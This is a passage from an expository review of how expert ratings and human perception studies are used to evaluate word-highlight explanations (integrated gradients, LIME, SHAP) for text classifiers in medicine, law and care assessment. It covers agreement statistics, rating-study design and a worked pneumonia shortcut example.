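A plain average put phrases that occurred only once in the collection at the top. Şerbetci and colleagues therefore also used homogeneity weighting, which favours phrases that matter for one prediction rather than for all seven. It adds up a phrase's positive scores over all texts and multiplies the sum by a factor that ranges from 0, for the phrase whose scores are most evenly spread across the predictions, to 1, for the phrase whose scores are most concentrated on one.

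One author then sorted the top 20 phrases for each prediction, 140 per method, into those that belonged to the correct area, those that belonged to another area and those that were irrelevant. The last two rows show the best and worst results for a simple linear classifier that counts words and phrases.

| Source of the phrases | Correct | Wrong area | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, homogeneity weighting | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
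| Relevance propagation, homogeneity weighting | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Relevance propagation, average | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Linear classifier, best version | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier, worst version | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.87 and 0.86 is one or two phrases out of 140, so the sorting task showed no real difference between integrated gradients and relevance propagation. Erasure tests did show a difference. When the researchers removed tokens from single texts in order of their scores, the classifier's F1 fell fastest with relevance propagation, and integrated gradients was a distant second. When they removed tokens from 500 test texts in order of the combined ranking, integrated gradients with homogeneity weighting, which scored highest in the sorting task, did about as well as a random ranking.

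Şerbetci and colleagues present this as a contradiction that shows how hard it is to evaluate explanations. A simpler interpretation is that the two tests measured different things. The author judged whether a phrase belonged to an area of life, while the classifier had to predict how much help the person needed. For self-sufficiency, the top phrases from integrated gradients included "personal hygiene" and "clothing", and the author judged all of the top five correct. "Personal hygiene" occurs more than 31,000 times in the collection. It identifies the topic well, but such a common phrase may be of little use for predicting the level of need.

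The sorting also gives credit for the same word more than once. For cognitive skills, the top five phrases were "patchy", "short-term memory patchy", "long-term memory patchy", "simple facts" and "facts". The author counted four of them as correct, although three contain the word "patchy".

These percentages reflect the classifier, the attribution method and the way of combining scores, so they don't measure faithfulness alone. The linear classifier shows this best, because its phrases did worst even though its attributions are exact, each being a weight multiplied by a feature's value. It may have learned less sensible patterns than the transformer.

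One of the study's authors sorted the phrases, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method produced each list. The result would have been more convincing if outside assessors had sorted the phrases blind, especially since the intended users are the care assessors who write such notes.

### The question decides what a rating measures

Suppose a doctor sees a discharge summary with highlights and the diagnosis that a classifier chose. Each of these statements could appear on a questionnaire about "explanation quality":

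| Statement to rate | What a high rating indicates |
|---|---|
| The highlighted words are good reasons for this diagnosis. | Plausibility |
| I would trust this explanation. | Trust, which may also depend on the diagnosis being right |
| The highlights would help me choose a diagnosis code. | Expected usefulness |
| The highlights show what the classifier relied on. | The doctor's guess about faithfulness |

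The doctor can rate the first statement from medical knowledge and the text. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can judge the last one just by looking at a highlight.

A good item also describes what each point on the scale means. In 2018, *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* had clinicians rate the phrases that models had found most relevant to ten conditions. A phrase got 0 if it was unrelated to the condition and 1 if clinical experience suggested a link, as with alcohol abuse and psychiatric disorder. It got 2 if, like a medication, it was related to the condition but not a definite sign of it, and 3 if it indicated the condition directly. The clinicians didn't know where the phrases came from. All four descriptions concern how a phrase relates to a condition, so the ratings measure little besides plausibility.

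The rating scale in *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024), a study of written explanations for Indian court judgments, combines several qualities in one score. A 3 means partly accurate but lacking critical details, a 4 means accurate, relevant and comparable to the reference text, and a 5 means possibly better than the expert's own explanation. An explanation that covers every detail but gets one badly wrong has no obvious place on this scale, so one expert could reasonably give it a 2 and another a 4.

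Experts may give similar answers to questions meant to measure different things. In *Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications*, Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues (2022) asked seven doctors and a professional coder to rate highlights on 15 Swedish discharge summaries. They rated how trustworthy the explanation was, how satisfied they were with it, and how useful it would be as a recommendation for classifying the summary.

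| Item, rated 1 to 5 | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.47 | 2.99 |
| Satisfaction | 2.44 | 3.04 |
| Usefulness | 2.39 | 2.99 |

The mean ratings for the three items are nearly the same. The experts may have formed one general impression and repeated it for each item, in which case the three means should be counted as one result.

The design was otherwise careful. Dolk and colleagues drew the summaries at random and kept those the classifier had got wrong. They redrew the LIME and SHAP explanations in the same style, because the two normally look very different on screen. Both showed only the ten strongest features, with green for positive and red for negative. But to save computing time, the researchers ran LIME with 100 altered texts per explanation, while the LIME that did well in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used 3,000. SHAP's lead may not hold if LIME is run with more altered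 texts.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, about four ways to explain a classifier that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Each participant saw LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar past patients and reasons written by GPT-4. Showing similar patients was among the better methods for increasing trust, but it was the method participants least wanted to use in practice.

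GPT-4's written reasons were the most popular, preferred by 15 participants, compared with 12 for LIME and none for attention. Nobody gave them a negative rating for understandability or reasonableness. But GPT-4 was given only the note and the predicted outcome, not the classifier's workings, so its reasons could match the classifier's only by coincidence. In this survey, the explanations that participants found most plausible were therefore also the ones with the least reason to be considered faithful.

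The comments show why attention did badly. Twenty-one participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several objected to words like "of" and "with". Fourteen found that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking. Hou and Wang put such remarks under the theme "Explanation is accurate", although matching a clinician's expectations makes a highlight plausible, not accurate about the classifier. They checked the examples beforehand and avoided any with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, so the ratings are probably higher than users would give in daily work.

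Experts may rate highlights as useful without making better decisions with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of highlights on images, reports generally favourable ratings for trust and clarity. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction alone and 88.5% accurate when they also had highlights.

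### Ratings of integrated gradients are rare

Few experts have rated integrated gradients highlights on a Likert-type scale. The medical surveys by Dolk and by Hou used other methods. The radiologist and the care-need study's author scored words or sorted phrases instead of using such a scale.

In law, experts have mostly rated explanations other than highlights. For *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated 100 written explanations from four language models. They rated usefulness by whether an explanation helps a legal professional understand the court's reasoning, not the model's. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) evaluates explanations that are closer to highlights. Experts judged passages that two techniques had extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases, and found much of the text only weakly relevant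 to the outcome. Each expert assessed ten documents and needed about an hour per decision. The researchers later discarded the judgements of single passages and kept those of each document's passages taken together, for which the experts saw only the extracted text.

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) used integrated gradients, but compared the scores with paragraphs that experts had selected instead of asking experts for ratings. On one test set, an ordinary classifier scored 29.7, barely above the 28.2 for a random ranking.

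In a small but direct test from psychology, Aghababaei and colleagues had three psychologists rate integrated gradients highlights for agency, or goal-directedness. For each text, the psychologists rated hits (parts correctly identified as agentic) and false alarms (parts incorrectly identified as agentic) as none, some, many or all. Asking about both is useful because a highlight that covers the whole text would score well on hits but badly on false alarms.

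Most texts got high ratings for hits, while false alarms occurred in about 20% of them. The ratings were best for short texts and for texts that expressed agency strongly. Aghababaei and colleagues regard this as strong support for the method, but several of their choices favoured it. They used only texts that the model gave a clearly positive or negative agency score. They also removed 22 of the original 200 because at least one psychologist thought the model had confused high with low agency. Before the psychologists saw the highlights, software removed scores with the wrong sign, grouped related words and hid everything below the average score. This processing should reduce the number of false alarms.

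The study had no random highlights for comparison. The psychologists also disagreed with one another more than the averages suggest. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.66 for hits and 0.63 for false alarms between two of them, but only 0.21 to 0.30 between the third and each of the other two. Aghababaei and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of locating agency in a text. If they are right, a fourth psychologist might have given noticeably different ratings.

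### Ratings that correlate perfectly and never agree

Likert-type ratings are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the steps between them may not be equal. Moving from 1 to 2 may take a small improvement, and moving from 4 to 5 a large one. Averages can also hide disagreement. Four ratings of 3 have the same mean as two 1s and two 5s, but only the second set shows that the highlights divided people. In Dolk and colleagues' survey, SHAP's means were close to 3, but the standard deviations were around 1.5 on a scale where the largest possible value is about 2, so many ratings must have been far from the middle. A study should report how many ratings fell on each point.

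Agreement between raters needs more care still. Suppose two experts rate the same five highlights:

| Highlight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Expert B rates every highlight exactly one point lower than Expert A, so the correlation between their ratings is 1 even though they never give the same rating. If a hospital accepts only highlights rated 4 or higher, it would accept three of the five using Expert A's ratings and one using Expert B's.

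Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each expert had handed out the same ratings in random order:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement here is 0. The expected agreement is 0.20, so kappa is −0.20 / 0.80 = −0.25, which is worse than chance. That seems too harsh for two experts who rank the highlights identically, because plain kappa treats a difference of one point like a difference of four. Weighted kappa uses the size of the differences instead:

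κ_w = 1 − average observed penalty / average expected penalty

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two ratings, which is 1 for every highlight. Pairing each of Expert A's ratings with each of Expert B's gives an expected penalty of 1.4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29. Quadratic weights square the differences, which leaves the observed penalty at 1 but raises the expected penalty to 3.08 and weighted kappa to 0.68. A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights therefore omits information needed to interpret it.

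The intraclass correlation divides the variation in the ratings into differences between highlights, differences in how strict the experts are, and remaining inconsistency. In the example, these variances are 1.3, 0.5 and 0. For absolute agreement, the intraclass correlation is the share that comes from the highlights, 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.72. The version for consistency leaves out the variance from strictness and gives 1.3 / (1.3 + 0) = 1. Both versions treat the steps on the scale as equal.

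| Measure | Result for the same ten ratings |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.29 |
| Exact agreement | 0.00 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.25 |

Consistency between experts is enough for comparing attribution methods if every expert rates every method equally often, because a strict expert then lowers every method's mean rating equally. Absolute agreement matters when a decision depends on the rating itself, as with the hospital's threshold of 4.

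More raters make the average rating more reliable. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of k experts has

reliability = 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

which is 0.67 for three experts and 0.84 for eight. The formula assumes that the experts' inconsistencies are independent. It can't help with a bias that they all share, such as a liking for technical terms.

### When 120 ratings are not 120 pieces of evidence

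Dolk and colleagues had eight experts rate LIME and SHAP highlights for 15 summaries, which gave 120 pairs of ratings on each item. In paired t-tests, SHAP did better on trust (p = 0.012), satisfaction (p = 0.002) and usefulness (p = 0.005). They argue that the test's usual assumptions don't matter for Likert data. That is defensible for the shape of the distribution, but not for the assumption that the 120 pairs are independent, because if SHAP produces a good highlight for one summary, all eight experts are likely to prefer it.

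Suppose the eight experts' preferences on the same summary have a correlation of 0.3. The 120 pairs then contain only as much information as about 39 independent pairs (120 / (1 + 7 × 0.3)). The largest of the three t values would fall from 3.19 to 1.81, below the significance threshold of about 2. The paper doesn't report the actual correlation, so SHAP may still be better, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

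A mixed model deals with this by estimating how much the ratings vary between experts and between texts. A version for ordinal data is

ln(P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k)) = θ_k − β·m − u_r − v_t

Here θ_k marks the boundary between rating k and the next, so the steps between ratings don't have to be equal. The variable m is 0 for LIME and 1 for SHAP, and a positive β means that SHAP tends to get higher ratings. The term u_r is how generously expert r rates, and v_t is how well explanations of text t do in general. The model also needs a term that lets the difference between the methods vary by text, because one method may do unusually well on some texts. A similar term can let the difference vary by expert.

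No statistical model can make up for having very few experts. Eight doctors give only a rough idea of how much doctors differ, and one gives no idea at all. Having the same experts rate more texts doesn't solve this, because a thousand ratings by one radiologist still reflect only that person's judgement.

### A sound rating study

The following protocol avoids most of the problems in these studies:

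1. Decide on one main question, such as whether the highlighted words are good reasons for the label. Add a second item on whether the highlight misses important reasons. Describe every point on the scale, and try out the items with experts who won't take part in the study.
2. Draw the texts at random before looking at any highlights. Include texts that the classifier got wrong and report them separately.
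3. Have the experts mark the important words in the plain text, and save these marks before they see a highlight. Collect the ratings some weeks later, or from different experts, so that people don't simply check the highlight against marks they have just made.
4. Prepare control highlights for the same texts. One control colours random words, and another shows the attributions for a class that the classifier didn't choose.
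5. Give all the highlights the same colours, the same number of words and the same clean-up. Hide which method produced them and show them in random order. Tell the experts beforehand that some highlights are controls, but not which.
6. Use several experts from outside the research team, and have at least two rate each highlight.
7. Choose the main analysis in advance. Publish the individual ratings along with the measure of agreement and its weights.
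8. Run an erasure test on the same highlights.

Having experts rate randomly highlighted words shows what a poor highlight scores. If integrated gradients averages 3.6 and random words average 3.4, the 3.6 is little evidence that the method chooses words well. Scores this close can easily occur in a short scan order where most words are relevant. The random words should also be the same parts of speech as the words they are compared with. If one highlight contains only nouns and the other includes "of" and "with", the ratings may reflect only that difference.

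The wrong-class control tests whether experts consider the label when they rate a highlight. For example, for an order that the classifier assigned to the brain mass protocol, the control shows the attributions for the stroke protocol but presents them as reasons for "brain mass". If experts rate it as highly as the real highlight, they are probably giving high ratings to any words that sound medical. The control is less useful when the two classes share most of their evidence, so researchers should choose classes that an expert can tell apart.

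Eight experts and 60 texts would be enough for a modest study with four types of highlight: integrated gradients, a rival method and the two controls. Each expert sees every text once, with 15 texts for each type of highlight, and the type shown for each text rotates between experts. This gives 480 ratings, two for each combination of text and highlight type. Experts can't identify a control by comparing highlights of the same text, because they see only one.

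The rating question needs careful wording when the classifier is wrong. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* extracted the five most important words from every medical report, whether or not the classifier was right, because the aim was to explain the model as it is. If experts are asked whether the words are good reasons for "the diagnosis" in a misclassified report, this could mean the correct label or the classifier's. The question should name the classifier's label and ask whether the highlighted words could support it. Highlights for some wrong labels will get high ratings because the text is ambiguous, and the experts' own marks from step 3 can help to identify these cases.

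The erasure test in the last step can show, text by text, whether the highlights that experts like also affect the classifier's prediction. Şerbetci and colleagues ran both kinds of test, but the author who did the sorting judged only lists of phrases, not the highlights on single texts. With both results for each highlight, a researcher could see how often experts give high ratings to words that barely affect the prediction.

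## Experiments on how readers interpret highlighted text

A rating depends on both the importance scores and how the rater reads the colours that represent them. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how accurately people read such colours. Participants saw sentences with the words coloured in shades of red and rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one of the words had been to the model. The shade shows the word's importance, so ideally nothing else about the word or the sentence would affect the rating.

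### Random colours

In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each rated one word in each of 150 short sentences from online reviews. The instructions described the highlights as coming from a sentiment classifier, but the scores were random and differed for each participant. A real classifier would tend to give words like "awful" a deep colour, making it hard to tell whether people were responding to the colour or the meaning.

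Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It works like the mixed model for comparing LIME and SHAP ratings, except that each property of a word can have a curved effect instead of a straight-line one:

L = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + u_r + v_t

L is a hidden score for perceived importance, and the functions f are curves fitted to the data. The terms u_r and v_t again allow for differences between participants and between texts. The full model also includes combinations of properties. The thresholds between neighbouring ratings were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22. A word with an L of 4 would therefore most likely get a rating of 4, and a word with an L of 6 would most likely get a 5.

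Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so participants broadly understood the highlights. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, as did words whose neighbours in the ranking had deeper colours. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

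The participants' comments partly explain this. One person counted four shades in a sentence and rated "Absolutely" 3 because they judged its shade to be the third darkest. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. The same person gave a faintly coloured symbol a 1 because they thought it had no colour.

Schuff and colleagues regard the effect of a word's sentiment as a bias, in which people report what would matter to them instead of what mattered to the model. This can be reasonable, since someone who suspects that a highlight is inaccurate has good reason to doubt a full stop highlighted in red. But their rating then mixes what the highlight shows with what they find believable.

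### Integrated gradients scores

A second experiment used German sentences, a supposed fact-checking model and 25 participants, again with random colours. The third used English reviews again, with 150 new sentences, 60 new participants and integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary coloured highlights.

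| Property | English, random | German, random | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late the sentence came in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
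| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Apart from colour, only word length affected ratings in all three experiments. The effects that disappeared with integrated gradients may still exist, because that experiment was less able to detect them. Each participant saw only 50 sentences with ordinary colours, which gave 3,000 ratings instead of 7,500 and left less time for ratings to drift. The effect of sentiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and real scores make it harder to separate from the effect of colour.

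### Bars and corrected colours

The participants in the third experiment saw the other 100 sentences in two alternative displays, 50 in each. One replaced the colours with bars, drawn apart from the text and equally wide for every word, so that long words didn't take up more of the display. The other adjusted the colours using the model from the first experiment:

1. Predict how important a word will seem, given its colour, its length and the other properties.
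2. Predict how important the same colour would seem on a word in a neutral reference context.
3. If the first prediction is higher, make the colour lighter. If it is lower, make it deeper.
4. Move to the next word, and go through the sentence repeatedly, because each change can alter the ranking of the other words.

| Significant effect on ratings | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
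| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| How late the sentence came | No | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment | No | No | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | No | Yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length, as Schuff and colleagues had expected. The researchers also credit the corrected colours with removing the drift over time, but the drift wasn't significant with ordinary colours in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so there was little drift to remove. The corrected colours came with more significant distortions than the ordinary ones. Bars are therefore the better-supported alternative, though only for word length.

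The display also changed the general level of the ratings. Bars lowered L by 0.60 and corrected colours raised it by 1.11. The thresholds in this experiment were 1.3 to 1.95 apart, so the shifts are less than half a rating point for bars and more than half for corrected colours.

Experts may, however, find bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by study type and rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful they found highlights that showed attention weights. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75. Both the bars and the question differed from those of Schuff and colleagues, since these bars grew in length beneath each word and the experts rated helpfulness, not importance to the model. Still,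 the gap of 0.83 is larger than any between LIME and SHAP in the survey by Dolk and colleagues, which also used a five-point scale, so changing the display can matter as much as changing the attribution method.

### The influence of neighbouring words

In "New York", a deep colour on "New" might make "York" look important too. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. Crowdworkers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. Sixty-four of them saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

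The analysis also included the difference between a word's score and the scores of its left and right neighbours, and it separated neighbours in the same phrase from unrelated ones. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey" or "New Zealand".

When the scores were random, readers rated a word with a medium shade closer to the score of its left neighbour if both words were in the same phrase. A deeply coloured "New" therefore made "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a deeply coloured one. A right neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect.

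With SHAP scores, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect. They raised the ratings of faintly coloured words but had the opposite effect on words with medium shades. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words are related, whereas random scores are not. The evidence for the pull from left neighbours is also fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.04 that rose to 0.08 when the researchers used another measure of how often words occur together. Neighbours probably matter, but the pattern isn't stable enough for software to correct the colours.

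The effect of word length is more reliable, since it appeared with both random and SHAP scores and in all three earlier experiments. Both teams used shades of a single colour, so it is still unclear how people read "good" highlighted in green next to "not" highlighted in red.

### Highlighting words or sentences

Highlighting whole sentences is one way to avoid confusion caused by neighbouring words. With integrated gradients, this only requires adding up the scores of each sentence's tokens. Zafar and colleagues compared word and sentence highlights by having crowdworkers label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each participant saw 50 texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlight covered 10% of the text.

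| Display | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, time | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 35 min | 0.62 | 38 min |
| Words | 0.80 | 35 min | 0.61 | 52 min |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 min | 0.65 | 34 min |

Zafar and colleagues also combined accuracy and speed into one measure, how much information per second a person's labels give about the correct labels. On Wikipedia articles, this was more than twice as high with sentences as with words. They conclude that sentence highlights are significantly better, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between words and sentences needed a p-value of 0.017 or lower to be significant, but the p-value was 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles.

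The evidence is weaker still because the tests treat every label as independent, even though the 650 labels for film reviews with highlighted words came from just 13 people. No group had more than 15 participants. The 18-minute difference on Wikipedia articles could also be due to chance, given how much the times varied between participants.

These results suggest that scattered words may be harder to use than continuous text, but they don't establish it. Participants were most accurate on the film reviews when nothing was highlighted, which is a reason for caution about highlights in general. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), participants had no significant preference between sentence highlights and highlights at several levels of detail.

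Sentence highlights also give readers less information about the classifier. Zafar and colleagues removed text from film reviews in order of its integrated gradients scores until BERT changed its prediction. On average, they had to remove 39% of the text when removing single tokens, but 78% when removing whole sentences. If a highlighted sentence ends in "7/10", the reader can't tell whether the rating or the praise before it mattered. A display could colour the sentence lightly and its highest-scored words more deeply, but none of these experiments compared the accuracy of this display with that of plain word highlights.

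### How arguments sway plausibility ratings

What appears alongside an item may also influence how people rate it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to everyday questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Here, "plausible" describes the answer, not an explanation of a model. Some participants also saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. The table shows how the mean ratings differed from earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

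| Argument shown | Social IQA, correct answer | Social IQA, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, correct answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering ratings by more than a point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious introduces doubt. Different people gave the ratings with and without arguments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the smaller shifts.

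These findings apply to highlights only by analogy, because a highlight draws attention to words without arguing for anything. Its effect could be much weaker. But a highlight also presents selected evidence for a label, and seeing it may make an expert find the label, and then the highlighted words, more convincing.

### Laypeople and experts

Schuff et al., Jacovi et al., Zafar et al. and Palta et al. all recruited laypeople online. Zafar et al. left medical abstracts out of their survey because labelling them would have required experts. Carvallo et al. studied experts, but only five, and didn't ask them how important they thought each word was to the model.

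It is therefore unknown whether radiologists would overrate long words or be influenced by neighbouring words. The effects could be stronger in experts, who have firmer opinions about which words should matter and may discount colours that contradict them. They could also be weaker if experts read more carefully. Repeating the first experiment with radiologists and randomly coloured radiology reports would answer this without needing a classifier.

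### Choosing a display for a rating study

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers who ask experts to rate highlights should assume these effects could occur. This is another reason to use the same display for every method, and to group words into phrases for all methods or none.

Because people judge shades relative to one another, each text should have a legend showing the colours for the lowest and highest possible scores. The legend works only if the colour scale is fixed. The faintest shade should be clearly visible, and words that score too low for it should have no colour.

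Control highlights on random words should match the real highlights in word length, frequency and part of speech. Otherwise, a method that favours long technical terms could get higher ratings just because its highlights cover more of the page. Practice examples can help raters get used to the colours, but the English ratings were still rising after 150 sentences, so a random order is also necessary.

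Experts should give their ratings before they see the classifier's confidence or any written explanation. Researchers can also show a separate group of experts some of the highlights as bars instead of colours. If experts rate integrated gradients above SHAP with colours but not with bars, the difference may come from the display.

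## What a mismatch between highlights and experts means

When an expert rejects a highlight, the classifier may be at fault, but the attribution method may be wrong, or the expert may have overlooked something. The text may also contain two good reasons for the label, and the expert may have named one while the classifier used the other. Telling these cases apart requires changing the text and running the classifier again, or asking a second expert.

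| Explanation of the mismatch | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The classifier uses a shortcut | Removing the highlighted words changes the output, and the same words produce the same label in texts where it is wrong |
| The attribution misreports the classifier | Removing the highlighted words hardly changes the output, even in a text that already lacks the expert's words |
| The expert's marks are incomplete or contested | Other experts, who haven't seen the highlight, mark the highlighted words |
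| The text has several sufficient cues | Experts still reach the label with the marked words hidden, and the classifier responds to the other cue only where it is a sound reason |

Testing the attribution takes two removals because of redundant words like "superb" and "brilliant", where deleting only one may change nothing.

### A note about pneumonia

An invented clinic note reads: "Cough for three days. Crackles at right base. Started amoxicillin." A classifier labels it "pneumonia". A doctor marks "crackles at right base" as the reason, because crackling sounds low in the lung suggest an infection there. Integrated gradients puts most of the colour on "amoxicillin", an antibiotic. The table gives the logit for "pneumonia" minus the logit for "no pneumonia", so the classifier predicts "pneumonia" when the number is positive.

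| Text | Difference between the logits |
|---|---|
| The full note | 3.0 |
| Without "Crackles at right base" | 2.7 |
| Without "Started amoxicillin" | −0.6 |
| Without either sentence | −0.9 |
| "Paracetamol" in place of "amoxicillin" | −0.5 |
| A new note: "Painful tooth abscess. Started amoxicillin." | 2.1 |

Removing the sentence about the antibiotic lowers the output by 3.6, while removing the one about the crackles lowers it by only 0.3. Replacing the antibiotic with a painkiller has nearly the same effect as deleting the sentence, so the drop doesn't come from the gap in the text. The highlight therefore correctly showed that this classifier relies on the antibiotic. Removing both sentences lowers the output by 3.9, the sum of the separate effects, so the classifier doesn't rely more on the crackles when the antibiotic is missing.

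Three other doctors then read the note without the sentence about crackles. Two of them still choose "pneumonia", because a cough treated with an antibiotic makes it likely. The first doctor had left out a cue that colleagues accept, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the classifier is at fault. However, the classifier also predicts pneumonia for the patient with a tooth abscess, so it is using the antibiotic as a shortcut. If the abscess note had scored −2, the antibiotic could have counted as a second sound cue. A real investigation would need many such notes, because a single odd result is weak evidence.

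### When highlights and experts agree

If the first doctor had also marked "amoxicillin", the highlight would have matched the marks and nobody would have had a reason to write the abscess note. A classifier can use a word that experts consider relevant in the wrong way, and this can only be found by testing it on text where the word appears in a new context.

A match can also come from the attribution method alone. For example, a method could highlight the rarest words in every text. In medical notes these are mostly technical terms, so the highlights would overlap well with doctors' marks, although the method uses no information about the classifier. It would produce the same highlights on an untrained copy of the classifier, which would show that they don't depend on what the classifier learned. Planting a shortcut would also expose the problem, unless the planted token was rare. An erasure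 test is another check. In the German study of care needs, the phrase ranking that looked most sensible did no better on this test than a random one.

If the match between the highlighted words and the experts' choices is genuine, removing the words they share changes the classifier's output, an untrained classifier produces different highlights, and the trained classifier handles the same words correctly in new texts.

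### Reports of side effects in Sweden

Patients and health workers report suspected side effects to the Swedish Medical Products Agency, which needs to find the serious reports quickly. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers to identify these reports from their free text. Three were versions of BERT whose earlier training included general, clinical or side-effect texts, and the fourth was a small Swedish GPT model. Their accuracy on new reports was between 81% and 83%.

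In this case the experts' reasons are set out in a written rule, under which a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or results in a birth defect. Dürlich and colleagues grouped words under these five criteria and measured their importance with integrated gradients and expected gradients. For integrated gradients, they used mask tokens as the baseline for the BERT models. Expected gradients uses a collection of real reports as baselines instead of one artificial text.

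Words about all five criteria counted towards "serious" overall, although nobody had given the classifiers the rule. With integrated gradients, words about death were one of the two most important groups for every classifier, and words about disability also mattered for all four. Words about threats to life mattered most for the GPT model and much less for the others. With expected gradients, death came first for all four classifiers. Birth defects came last with both methods, but that group had only four words.

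Dürlich and colleagues also checked whether the methods would favour the search terms that the agency's assessors use to find serious reports, regardless of training. In the trained classifiers, words that matched these terms had average integrated gradients scores of 0.035 to 0.070, compared with 0.001 to 0.010 for all other words. Before the classifiers had learned the task, the averages for the search terms were close to zero. This is good evidence that the match came from training and not from the attribution method. It doesn't show that the classifiers use the words correctly in any single report, because the scores are averages over 2,997 reports and the researchers didn't test whether removing words changed the predictions.

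The classifiers ranked the words quite differently. Across the whole vocabulary, the integrated gradients rankings from two different models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.28. The correlation was 0.65 between ten copies of one model trained with different random seeds, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the differences between models. With expected gradients, the correlation was only 0.17 even between the ten copies, which makes that method's differences between models hard to interpret.

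Another explanation, missing from the table above, is that the label may be wrong. An assessor relabelled the 345 reports that two of the classifiers had both got wrong. Of the 277 that the agency had recorded as serious, the assessor called 65% non-serious. European guidelines forbid assessors to downgrade a report that its sender has called serious, even if nothing in it meets the criteria. Of the 68 recorded as non-serious, the assessor called 44% serious. However, the assessor saw only these errors, so the new labels could only improve the classifiers' results.

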